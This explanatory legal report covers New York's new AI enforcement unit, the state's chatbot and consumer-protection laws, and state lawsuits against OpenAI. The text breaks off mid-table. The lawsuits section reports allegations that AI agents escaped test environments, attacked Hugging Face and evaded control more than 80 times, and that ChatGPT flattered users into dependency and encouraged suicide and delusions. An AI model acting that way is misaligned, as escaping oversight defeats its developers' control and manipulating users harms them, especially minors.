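# New York's ASSET unit beyond frontier models: chatbots, privacy, cybersecurity and consumer protection

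## What did New York's attorney general announce in November 2026?

On Tuesday 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James, the state's chief legal officer, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), a team in her office. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, a state law on the developers of the most advanced AI models. Its remit also covers companion chatbots, businesses that fail to protect customers' data, scams and misleading sales practices, and intimate images made or altered with AI.

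Congress has passed few laws on AI, so states are passing their own. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that state legislatures are considering many bills that would use consumer protection law to make AI more transparent and restrain chatbots, with New York and California leading. State attorneys general usually enforce such laws. New York's attorney general now has several new AI statutes to enforce, along with much older rules on deception and data security that apply to AI companies as they do to any other business.

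### The unit and its duties

In the weekly newsletter *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) placed the unit in the Economic Justice Division, which deals with misconduct by businesses. James wrote that the unit will focus on how new technology affects data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. That bureau already handles online privacy, data security and consumer cases about the internet, so the two overlap a lot. James did not say in the newsletter which would take a case that falls to both, such as one against a chatbot company that leaks its users' conversations.

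Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel for the Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). The unit was not fully staffed when James announced it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) described Phillips as the incoming leader and hiring as under way. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, also reported that the office was still building the team. Neither article gave a headcount or a budget.

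The unit's main job is to enforce statutes. According to Fox-Sowell, it will *lead* enforcement of the RAISE Act and *help* enforce the other laws. A privacy or fraud case may therefore stay with the bureau that would have handled it anyway, with ASSET staff assisting.

The unit will also share technical knowledge with investigators elsewhere in the office. This help could reach further than its enforcement work because it does not depend on any AI statute. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the office's cases, lists activity during 2025 in financial services, labour and gig work, health care, antitrust and other fields. An investigator in any of these fields may encounter a company that uses an AI model to set prices or screen applicants, and may need help finding out what the model does.

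The unit will also draft policy proposals, which become law only if the legislature passes them and the governor signs them. The attorney general's office did this kind of work before the unit existed. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, Gonzalez worked closely with James's office and with Common Sense Media, a non-profit group concerned with children and technology, on a bill to bar unsafe chatbot features for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, less than three weeks before James announced the unit that will help enforce it. The law lets the attorney general issue binding regulations under it, which is a stronger power than making proposals.

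The office had already warned about investment scams that use AI-made impersonations of celebrities, FingerLakes1.com noted. In September 2026 it had also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

### The RAISE Act in brief

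The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers of these models, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. Every frontier developer must publish basic information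 about each new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The reports go to a separate body in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Harm to one teenager from a chatbot, or the theft of card numbers from a shop, falls far below the Act's thresholds.

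### What a state attorney general can do

In a civil case, the attorney general's office investigates a business and, if it finds a breach of the law, negotiates a settlement or sues on behalf of the people of the state. A judge can order the business to pay money, or to change or stop what it is doing. The penalties do not include prison, and the office generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and can end in a prison sentence. County district attorneys bring most of New York's criminal cases, although the attorney general has criminal powers in some areas.

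The newsletter in which James described the ASSET unit also covers both civil and criminal cases. In the same week, the office sued the owners and operators of a former Rochester hotel for allegedly exploiting immigrant workers, and announced the arrest of a Bronx real estate broker on suspicion of leaving convictions and pending charges out of her licence renewal application. The newsletter also reported the end of a case against a Syracuse landlord who had ignored a court order to deal with lead in rented homes. After the office went back to court and asked for a finding of contempt, the landlord must now sell every rental property within 180 days and may never again own or manage one in New York. As that case shows, a civil order that looks mild at first can lead to harsher penalties if a business disobeys it, because the business is then defying a court.

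For AI products, the clearest list of civil remedies is in the new chatbot law for minors, printed as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The attorney general can ask a court for:

- an injunction, meaning an order to stop the unlawful conduct, which the office may seek even before the conduct has begun if a business is "about to engage" in it;
- restitution of money or property that the business obtained through the violation, and damages for the harm it caused;
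- disgorgement, which makes the business give up its gains and can extend to destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it;
- civil penalties, paid to the state, of up to $25,000 per violation.

The office's non-monetary remedies often matter more than the payments. Gibson Dunn found that in 2025 the office increasingly combined payments with compliance monitors, industry bans, marketing restrictions and changes to how a company operates. An attorney general can also act against an AI company without an AI statute. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their ordinary consumer protection laws. Levy summarised the complaint as alleging that OpenAI harmed children and deceived adults.

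A licensing regulator, by contrast, decides who may operate, sets conditions, and can withdraw permission without first winning a lawsuit. The attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong and has to persuade a judge. The RAISE Act uses both approaches, although DIGIT is only a mild version of a licensing body. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of oversight costs. If it fails to file, DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. But the Act contains no step at which DIGIT approves a model as safe. The attorney general must bring a civil action to seek the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier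 developers must also report incidents.

The chatbot law for minors has no counterpart to DIGIT. Operators, the businesses that provide a chatbot to users, do not have to register before they launch. The attorney general's office writes the detailed rules, runs the complaints website and brings the lawsuits. Because the law does not require operators to report incidents, the office has to rely more on its own ability to notice problems.

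### The other laws in the announcement

FingerLakes1.com gave the fullest list of the laws that James's office named besides the RAISE Act, and Fox-Sowell's shorter list agrees with it. The table also shows who must comply. Several of these laws are part of the General Business Law, which contains most of New York's consumer rules.

| Subject | Law | Who must comply | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
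| Telling users that a chatbot is not human, and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts | 2025 companion law (Article 47 of the General Business Law) | Anyone who operates or provides an AI companion in New York | 5 November 2025 |
| Chatbot features considered unsafe for under-18s | 2026 minors' chatbot law (Article 48; bill S9051B/A10379C) | Operators of conversational AI systems with users in New York, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service | 1 January 2027 in the printed text; June 2027 in coverage of the announcement |
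| Data security | State data-security law, chiefly the SHIELD Act | Businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information | Already in force |
| Deceptive business practices | General Business Law | Businesses of every kind | Already in force |
| Harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-made ones | State laws on intimate images | Anyone who distributes such images | Already in force |
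| Advertisements that use AI in place of human performers | Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act | Those who produce the advertisements | Already in force |

The law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives the start date of the companion law. The attorney general enforces that law, and the penalties help fund suicide prevention programmes, the public radio station WSHU (2025) reported.

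The list mixes laws written for AI with laws that apply whatever tool a business uses. The general laws, on data security and deceptive practices, may well produce much of the unit's work, because they are in force now and cover far more companies. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, extended the deceptive-practices law to unfair and abusive conduct. Only the attorney general may bring these new kinds of claims, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). Customers can still sue under the statute only for deception, even if the office does not act against conduct that is unfair but not deceptive.

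Sources conflict on when the minors' chatbot law takes effect. The printed bill says 1 January 2027, and Levy and LaCasse (2026), in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, gave the same date when Hochul signed it. Three weeks later FingerLakes1.com, reporting what the attorney general had announced, gave June 2027. A follow-up amendment might explain the later date, but this is a guess. New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will revise it, as happened with the RAISE Act. Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the revised one on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the revision replaced a start ninety days after enactment with the fixed date of 1 January 2027. Unless an amendment changes it, the January date in the chatbot law's printed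 text binds operators.

FingerLakes1.com, Fox-Sowell, EconoTimes and James's newsletter all leave out two laws that the attorney general also enforces. The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act restricts addictive social media features for minors, and the Stop Hiding Hate Act requires large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they moderate content such as hate speech. Their absence is fairly weak evidence about what the unit will do, because Fox-Sowell presented the laws listed in that article as examples. Both missing laws are also about social media platforms, so the office may have left them with the staff who already handle them.

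The unit will probably have to apply the SAFE for Kids Act in any case. The minors' chatbot law requires operators to establish users' ages by methods permitted under that act, which is Article 45 of the General Business Law. Anyone in the office who investigates whether a chatbot company checked a user's age properly will have to apply the rules made under the act, or the chatbot law's interim standard if those rules are not yet in effect.

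## How can general consumer law reach a business that uses AI?

New York can act against an AI company under three provisions that do not mention AI: section 349 of the General Business Law, on deceptive practices; section 350 of the same law, on false advertising; and section 63(12) of the Executive Law, on repeated fraud or illegality.

### The three older statutes

Section 349 bans deceptive acts in any business, trade or service in the state. The legislature never defined "deceptive", so New York's highest court adopted an objective test in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995). Conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, acting reasonably, about something material, meaning something that would affect the consumer's choice. The attorney general does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost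 money. Intent matters mainly in private suits, where a judge may raise the damages for a willful or knowing violation.

The statute also applies to companies based outside New York. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, the attorney general may sue anyone doing business in New York, "whether or not the person is without the state". This includes a California company whose chatbot New Yorkers use.

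Section 350 covers only advertising. Section 350-a defines an advertisement as false if it misleads in a material respect, and a court must consider what the advertisement leaves out as well as what it claims. Section 350 does not require intent either. A false advertisement will usually violate section 349 too, and the attorney general's office tends to plead the two together.

Under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, the attorney general must show repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in running a business. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so one advertising campaign can be enough. Fraud includes misrepresentation, concealment and false promises, and New York courts have not required proof of intent or proof that a customer relied on the falsehood. "Illegality" can mean a violation of another federal, state or local law. If a business repeatedly breaks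 a chatbot or data-security law, the attorney general can therefore add a section 63(12) claim to the one under that law.

### What the FAIR Business Practices Act added

A company can treat its customers badly without making a misleading claim or hiding anything material, and a law against deception does not cover that conduct. The legislature declared in the amended article's statement of purpose that a ban on deception alone had "proven insufficient" to protect New Yorkers (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 348*). Since 17 February 2026, section 349 has also banned unfair and abusive practices.

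A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. "Substantial injury" has the same meaning as in the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer protection statute, except that it also includes harm to people other than consumers.

A practice is *abusive* if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service. It is also abusive if the business takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

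- a person's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- a person's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it;
- a person's reasonable reliance on the business to act in their interests.

Neither test requires a false statement. The abusive test does not require proof of substantial injury either, or any weighing of benefits against harm.

An earlier version of the bill would have let private parties sue over unfair and abusive practices, according to Mondaq's *New York State Expands the Scope of Its Consumer Protection Statute*, but the final version lets only the attorney general bring those claims. How often the tests matter in practice therefore depends heavily on which cases James's office chooses to pursue.

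The act also changed whom the office can protect. Courts had limited section 349 to "consumer-oriented" conduct, which tended to exclude disputes between businesses. The new text lets the attorney general act whether or not a practice is consumer-oriented, so the office could protect a shop that bought a misleadingly advertised AI bookkeeping tool. This change may not last. In a memorandum quoted in WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026), the governor referred to an agreement with the legislature to amend the provision so that it would not override existing case law. The provision was still in the statute at the end of February 2026.

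New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) sets out the old and new versions of section 349, and several limits on the attorney general appear in both. The attorney general must normally give a business notice by certified mail and five business days to explain why the office should not sue. The office can skip this step when it seeks an urgent order and finds that notice would be against the public interest. A business also has a complete defence if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them. That defence currently looks weak for chatbot safety, because Congress has set few rules for companies to comply with.

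James's examples of unfair and abusive conduct came from older industries. They included student loan servicers that steer borrowers into the most expensive repayment plans, according to LexBlog's *New York's FAIR Business Practices Act Significantly Expands State Consumer Protection Law* (2026). But in *Raising the Bar* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring told companies to consider reviewing their use of AI in light of the act, along with their pricing and automatic renewals.

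### What the office and injured customers can obtain

The civil penalty for deceptive practices comes from section 350-d rather than section 349 itself. Section 350-d also covers false advertising, and section 350-e sets the private awards for false advertising.

| Claim | The attorney general can seek | An injured customer can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (section 349) | Injunction; restitution; civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation | Injunction; actual damages or $50, whichever is greater; up to triple damages, capped at $1,000, if the violation was willful or knowing |
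| Unfair or abusive practice (section 349) | The same | Nothing under this statute |
| False advertising (section 350) | The same | Injunction; actual damages or $500, whichever is greater; up to triple damages, capped at $10,000, if the violation was willful or knowing |
| Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality (section 63(12)) | Injunction, which can stop the business activity itself; restitution; damages | Nothing under this statute |

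The penalty depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. If 10,000 New Yorkers subscribed after seeing a false advertisement and the judge counted each subscription, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $5,000 if the judge counted the advertisement once. The 2026 minors' chatbot law allows up to $25,000 per violation, five times the general law's maximum, so the office has good reason to plead the newer law as well where both apply.

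Restitution is of limited use against AI companies because many people use chatbots for free and have no payment to recover. In those cases, the remaining remedies are penalties, damages under section 63(12) and orders to change the product.

### A chatbot advertised as safe for teenagers

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot in New York as "safe for teens". Before the launch, its staff simulated 1,000 long conversations with distressed 15-year-olds. In 60 of them the chatbot gave advice on hiding self-harm from parents. The company launched the product anyway and kept the slogan.

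The claim for deception and false advertising is the easy one to prove. The office needs the advertisement and the test report, but it does not have to find an injured teenager or prove that anyone in marketing had read the report. The report is still the best evidence, because it shows that the advertisement was false when the company made it. Materiality should be easy to show, since a parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares about what the advertisement promised.

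The company's best answer is probably that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim. Courts tolerate some sales talk, so "the friendliest chatbot around" would be hard to prosecute, but a statement about safety for a particular age group is closer to fact. The company could also argue that nobody takes "safe" to mean perfect, and that 94% of the test conversations went well. The strength of that argument depends on how bad the other 6% were. A more specific slogan, such as "never gives self-harm advice to under-18s", would leave the company with almost no defense.

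Once the office has proved deception, section 63(12) adds little difficulty, because the advertisement reached many people.

Unfairness is much harder to prove, mostly because the office would have to show that the product was likely to cause substantial injury, and the simulated conversations involved no real children. The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness excludes speculative harm and ordinarily excludes purely emotional harm, though risks to health and safety do count. The company would call experts to argue that a distressed teenager might have come to harm anyway, or that the chatbot helped more teenagers than it hurt.

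The state has a better case that people could not avoid the injury, because parents cannot guard against a danger that the company has measured but not disclosed. The weighing of benefits could go either way, and much depends on whether the court considers the whole chatbot or only the decision to launch it without fixing a known fault. If the court considers the whole chatbot, the company can cite benefits such as helping teenagers with algebra. The office would want the court to consider only the launch decision, because its only benefit is an earlier release date.

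The abusive claim probably falls between deception and unfairness. The company knew of a material risk that its users did not understand, and it gained customers as a result. The office would not have to prove injury or win an argument about benefits. But it would have to persuade a judge that the advantage was "unreasonable", and New York courts have had this test only since February. Congress used very similar words in a 2010 law on consumer finance, so decisions about lenders offer some guidance, though it is unclear how well they apply to a chatbot.

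If the company had released the chatbot without claiming it was safe, Section 350 would not apply. A deception claim would still be possible, because the *Oswego* court accepted that a business can deceive by withholding material information that it alone has, but it would be weaker than a claim based on a printed falsehood. The case would then depend more on the unfair and abusive tests. The FAIR Business Practices Act therefore matters most against companies that learn to stop calling their products safe.

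### The state suits against OpenAI

Other states have already brought cases much like this one, starting with Florida. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn Floridians of its dangers, and created a public nuisance by releasing it without proper safeguards.

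On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical, Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found. Their main charge is the one in the worked example: OpenAI advertised safety while its products did harm. The harms they list include:

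- encouraging or assisting suicide and violence;
- dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice;
- encouraging paranoia and delusions;
- collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

Arizona's complaint shows how such allegations become legal claims. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out its five counts. Three allege deception: making false statements about safety and suitability for teenagers; concealing design features, such as flattery and human-like behaviour, that foster dependency; and failing to tell consumers about hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from test environments. The other two allege unfairness, one for designing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks,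 and the other for offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.

New York could plead most of this under its own statutes. The count on false statements fits the decades-old language of sections 349 and 350. It would need the FAIR Business Practices Act for the unfairness counts, which a New York complaint filed a year earlier would have had to omit or recast as deception.

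Several states added claims from other laws. Arkansas pleaded negligence, defective design and breaches of its law on minors' online privacy. Montana used its general privacy statute. Iowa pointed to OpenAI's marketing to older people, which can trigger higher penalties under Iowa law. Section 349-c of New York's General Business Law similarly lets a court add a penalty of up to $10,000 for conduct against people aged 65 or over.

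The eight states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI puts specified safeguards in place. Florida has gone furthest in seeking an immediate order. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. It wants OpenAI to block minors and to obtain approval for each new model from a court-appointed evaluator, according to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026). Granting that request would be a large step for a court to take under a consumer statute. The evaluator could then stop a model's release, which DIGIT cannot do under the RAISE Act.

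California's suit against OpenAI extends consumer law to what the company does before a product reaches anyone. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) covered the suit on 16 November, the day before James announced the ASSET unit. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI had misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested such models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is suing under its general unfair-competition law and for public nuisance. New York could bring a similar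 deception claim, but it would have to show that assurances about laboratory practice were material to the people who read them.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teen version has safeguards against self-harm, violence and sexual content. The company also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company."

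These figures would help OpenAI most against the unfairness counts, where a court weighs benefits. They would help less against the deception counts, because an advertisement can be false even if most users are unharmed. An average of 15 minutes is also weak evidence about the few teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours, and the most serious allegations are likely to involve users like them.

None of the allegations has gone through a trial. As of early December 2026, news coverage had reported no ruling on Florida's request for an injunction or on the merits of the later suits. The states' strongest reason for optimism is Meta's August settlement of claims by nearly every state, which rested on similar legal theories. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children, ending a trial. But a settlement sets no precedent, and OpenAI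 may prefer to fight.

Politics is also part of the background. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans; Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat. Klibanoff noted that Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose AI product, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. Musk's funding of Paxton may help explain which company Texas chose to sue, but it has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

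### New York and the chatbot companies

New York is not among the eleven states above, and no New York suit against a chatbot company had appeared in the news by early December 2026. The closest New York action is in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented personalities. The company filed in October, and James joined other attorneys general in asking the court to require child-safety and privacy protections in any sale, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com. Without those protections, a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.

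Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* counted New York among the 41 states that, along with the District of Columbia, opposed the sale of user data on the terms proposed. Their October filing was a notice that raised concerns and reserved the right to object later, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This is a much smaller step than a lawsuit under section 349, but it shows that James's office is willing to spend time on chatbot companies and has worked alongside Republican offices on this one.

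### Prices set from personal data

General consumer law also covers businesses that merely use AI, such as a shop that lets software decide what each customer pays.

New York has a specific law on algorithmic pricing, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (section 349-a of the General Business Law), which took effect on 10 November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *New York Demands Information From Instacart About Algorithmic Pricing Experiments*. A business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display this notice clearly and near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The act does not ban the practice. The attorney general must first warn a business to stop violating the act, and can then seek an injunction and up to $1,000 per violation.

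James's best-known use of the act so far concerns the grocery delivery platform Instacart. In December 2025, the consumer testing organisation Consumer Reports and the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published a study of Instacart's prices in four US cities. Shoppers saw different prices for the same groceries at the same shop, and the cost of an identical basket differed by 7% on average, according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026). Consumer Reports found that some customers could pay up to 23% more than others for an item. That same month, Instacart announced that it had stopped its price experiments, including those run through its AI pricing tool, Eversight.

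On 8 January 2026 James sent Instacart a letter demanding information. Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* reported that her office wanted records of the pricing tests, and of the screens where customers would have seen a disclosure, by 29 January. The office also asked about Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, including Costco, Target and Coca-Cola. According to Consumer Reports, James complained that Instacart's disclosure was "buried on a page only accessible by clicking on fine print text". James does not appear to have announced a settlement or lawsuit since.

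The inquiry shows that whether a law applies can depend on what the software does. If Instacart used shoppers' personal data to decide who saw which price, a hidden disclosure looks like a straightforward violation. The disclosure act may not apply at all if Instacart assigned prices at random, as in an ordinary experiment, however unfair that seems to shoppers who paid more. The office needs the test records to find out which method Instacart used.

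If the prices were random, the office would have to rely on section 349. It could argue that shoppers reasonably expect one price for one item and that Instacart misled them by staying silent. The new unfairness test probably does not cover the experiments, because it took effect in February 2026, two months after Instacart says it ended them, and courts do not usually apply new liability to past conduct. Otherwise, unfairness might be a better fit than deception. Shoppers could not avoid an overcharge they could not see, and under the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement, a small loss to many people can add up to substantial injury, though Instacart could reply that other shoppers paid less. The disclosure act covers only the last few weeks of the experiments. A company that ran the same experiment today would face all of these claims.

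Other authorities are now looking at the same practice. On 27 January 2026, California's attorney general opened a sweep of businesses that use personal data to set individual prices, according to *Amidst Uncertainty from FTC, States Zero In on Dynamic and Algorithmic Pricing*, from the law firm Wiley. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since begun investigating "surveillance pricing". The investigation comes as the delivery company DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion.

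## What must the operator of a companion chatbot do today?

The 2025 companion law requires anyone who provides an "AI companion" to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human, whatever the user's age. These duties are more specific than those in the general consumer statutes, under which a chatbot company has to judge for itself what a court might find deceptive or unfair. The legislature passed the companion law in May 2025 as part of the state budget. Its five short sections appear in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The 2026 minors' chatbot law, which bars twelve features, will add to these duties in 2027.

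### Which chatbots count

Section 1700, printed as New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers AI systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The relationship can be intimate, romantic or platonic. The system must simulate it by doing all of the following:

- keeping information about past sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged;
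- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response;
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law does not cover a system that lacks any one of these. An operator might therefore try to avoid the law by switching off the unprompted questions. This is difficult because a chatbot can ask one in a conversation the user started, and a chatbot that never did so would be a fairly poor companion. For example, if a user complains about a bad day at work and the chatbot sympathises, then asks whether the user often feels alone there, the question probably goes beyond a direct response.

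The definition also excludes three kinds of system:

- those that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give information about its products, services or customer accounts;
- those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance;
- those that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity.

The table applies the definition to three invented products.

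| | Companion app | General assistant with memory | Shop's service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Acts as a friend and asks every evening how the user feels | Helps with writing, code and questions, and remembers past chats | Tracks parcels and handles returns |
| Remembers sessions and preferences to keep the user engaged | Yes | Probably | Past orders at most |
| Asks unprompted emotional questions | Yes | Sometimes | No |
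| Sustains a personal dialogue | Yes | With some users | No |
| Possible exclusion | None | Efficiency, research or technical assistance | Customer service |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | Unclear | No |

It is harder to tell whether the definition covers a general assistant. Many people start using one for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet and later confide in it, and with those users it may do everything on the list. Manatt reads the definition as covering chatbots that *act* as companions as well as those designed to be companions. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a business lobby's memorandum against the bill that became the 2026 minors' chatbot law, describes the 2025 definition more narrowly, as limited to systems specifically designed to simulate a sustained human relationship.

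The word "designed" supports the narrower reading, but the attorney general could look for evidence of design in the instructions a company gives its model, or in tests of which personality keeps users talking longest. The exclusion for efficiency tools also depends on how the company markets the product. An advertisement in which someone talks through a breakup with the assistant would weaken the company's claim to that exclusion. No court appears to have ruled on the question. Since the notices cost little, the maker of a general assistant may find it easier to comply than to argue that the law doesn't cover its product.

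The exclusion covers the shop's bot only while it sticks to customer service. If the shop also let it chat with lonely customers to keep them in the app, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the law would cover the bot only if it met the whole definition.

An "operator" is anyone who operates or provides the companion, and the term also covers affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. A start-up that builds its companion on another company's model is therefore responsible for that companion. A "user" is a person who uses the companion in New York for personal purposes, wherever the operator is based.

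### The protocol for suicidal users

Section 1701 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) bars anyone from providing an AI companion unless it contains a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must detect when a user expresses either and refer them to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line. Self-harm includes intentional self-injury without any wish to die, so a user who writes about cutting should get the referral even if they say they are not suicidal.

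The law does not define suicidal ideation or set a standard of accuracy for detecting it. As the law firm Nelson Mullins pointed out in *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, operators have to decide how to detect and respond to it. A filter that looks for "kill myself" will miss a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them. A very sensitive filter will send hotline numbers to people quoting song lyrics, who may learn to ignore the numbers. A court would probably ask what detection methods were available and what similar companies used. Manatt advises operators to test and monitor their protocols, which would also give them evidence of reasonable efforts.

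An operator probably does not break the law by missing one message, because its duty is to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts. A protocol that missed most such messages would be much harder to defend.

The law is less clear about what an operator must do after the referral. It does not expressly require the chatbot to end the conversation, or the operator to have a person review it, tell a parent or call an ambulance. Suppose a chatbot displays the 988 number and then keeps discussing methods of suicide. The operator could say that it detected the danger and made the referral. The attorney general could answer that the operator must also make reasonable efforts to *address* the danger, and that the referral is only a minimum, since what the law requires is "not limited to" detection and referral. The attorney general seems to have the better argument.

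Detection also intrudes on users' privacy, because the operator has to analyse intimate conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that detection duties make operators more likely to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users' mental health.

### The notices

Section 1702 requires the operator to give users a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, that they are not communicating with a human. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must give the notice at the beginning of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion without a break from 8 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. should get notices at 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 2 a.m.

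The rule works less well for people who use a companion in short bursts. A teenager who opens the app fifteen times a day for twenty minutes each time spends five hours on it, but the operator may have to show only one notice. The law does not define when an interaction ends, so an operator could try to restart the three-hour clock after every short pause. Showing a notice at the start of every session would avoid most disputes about this.

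The law does not prescribe exact wording, but the notice has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. A small "powered by AI" label may therefore not be enough, and a line in the terms of service would hardly be conspicuous.

Assemblymember Alex Bores explained the reminder's purpose in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people may know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human and react emotionally, and that the reminder interrupts that process. Researchers can test this psychological claim, and a notice could be lawful without having that effect.

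### How the penalty grows

Only the attorney general can enforce the companion law. Under section 1703 (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025), the office can seek an injunction, civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and any other remedy the court considers appropriate. The office does not have to warn an operator first, although it must do so under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act.

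Suppose a companion app has never shown a notice and has no protocol. The maximum depends on whether a judge treats the missing notice and the missing protocol as separate violations:

| Length of the violation | One penalty per day | Separate penalties for notice and protocol |
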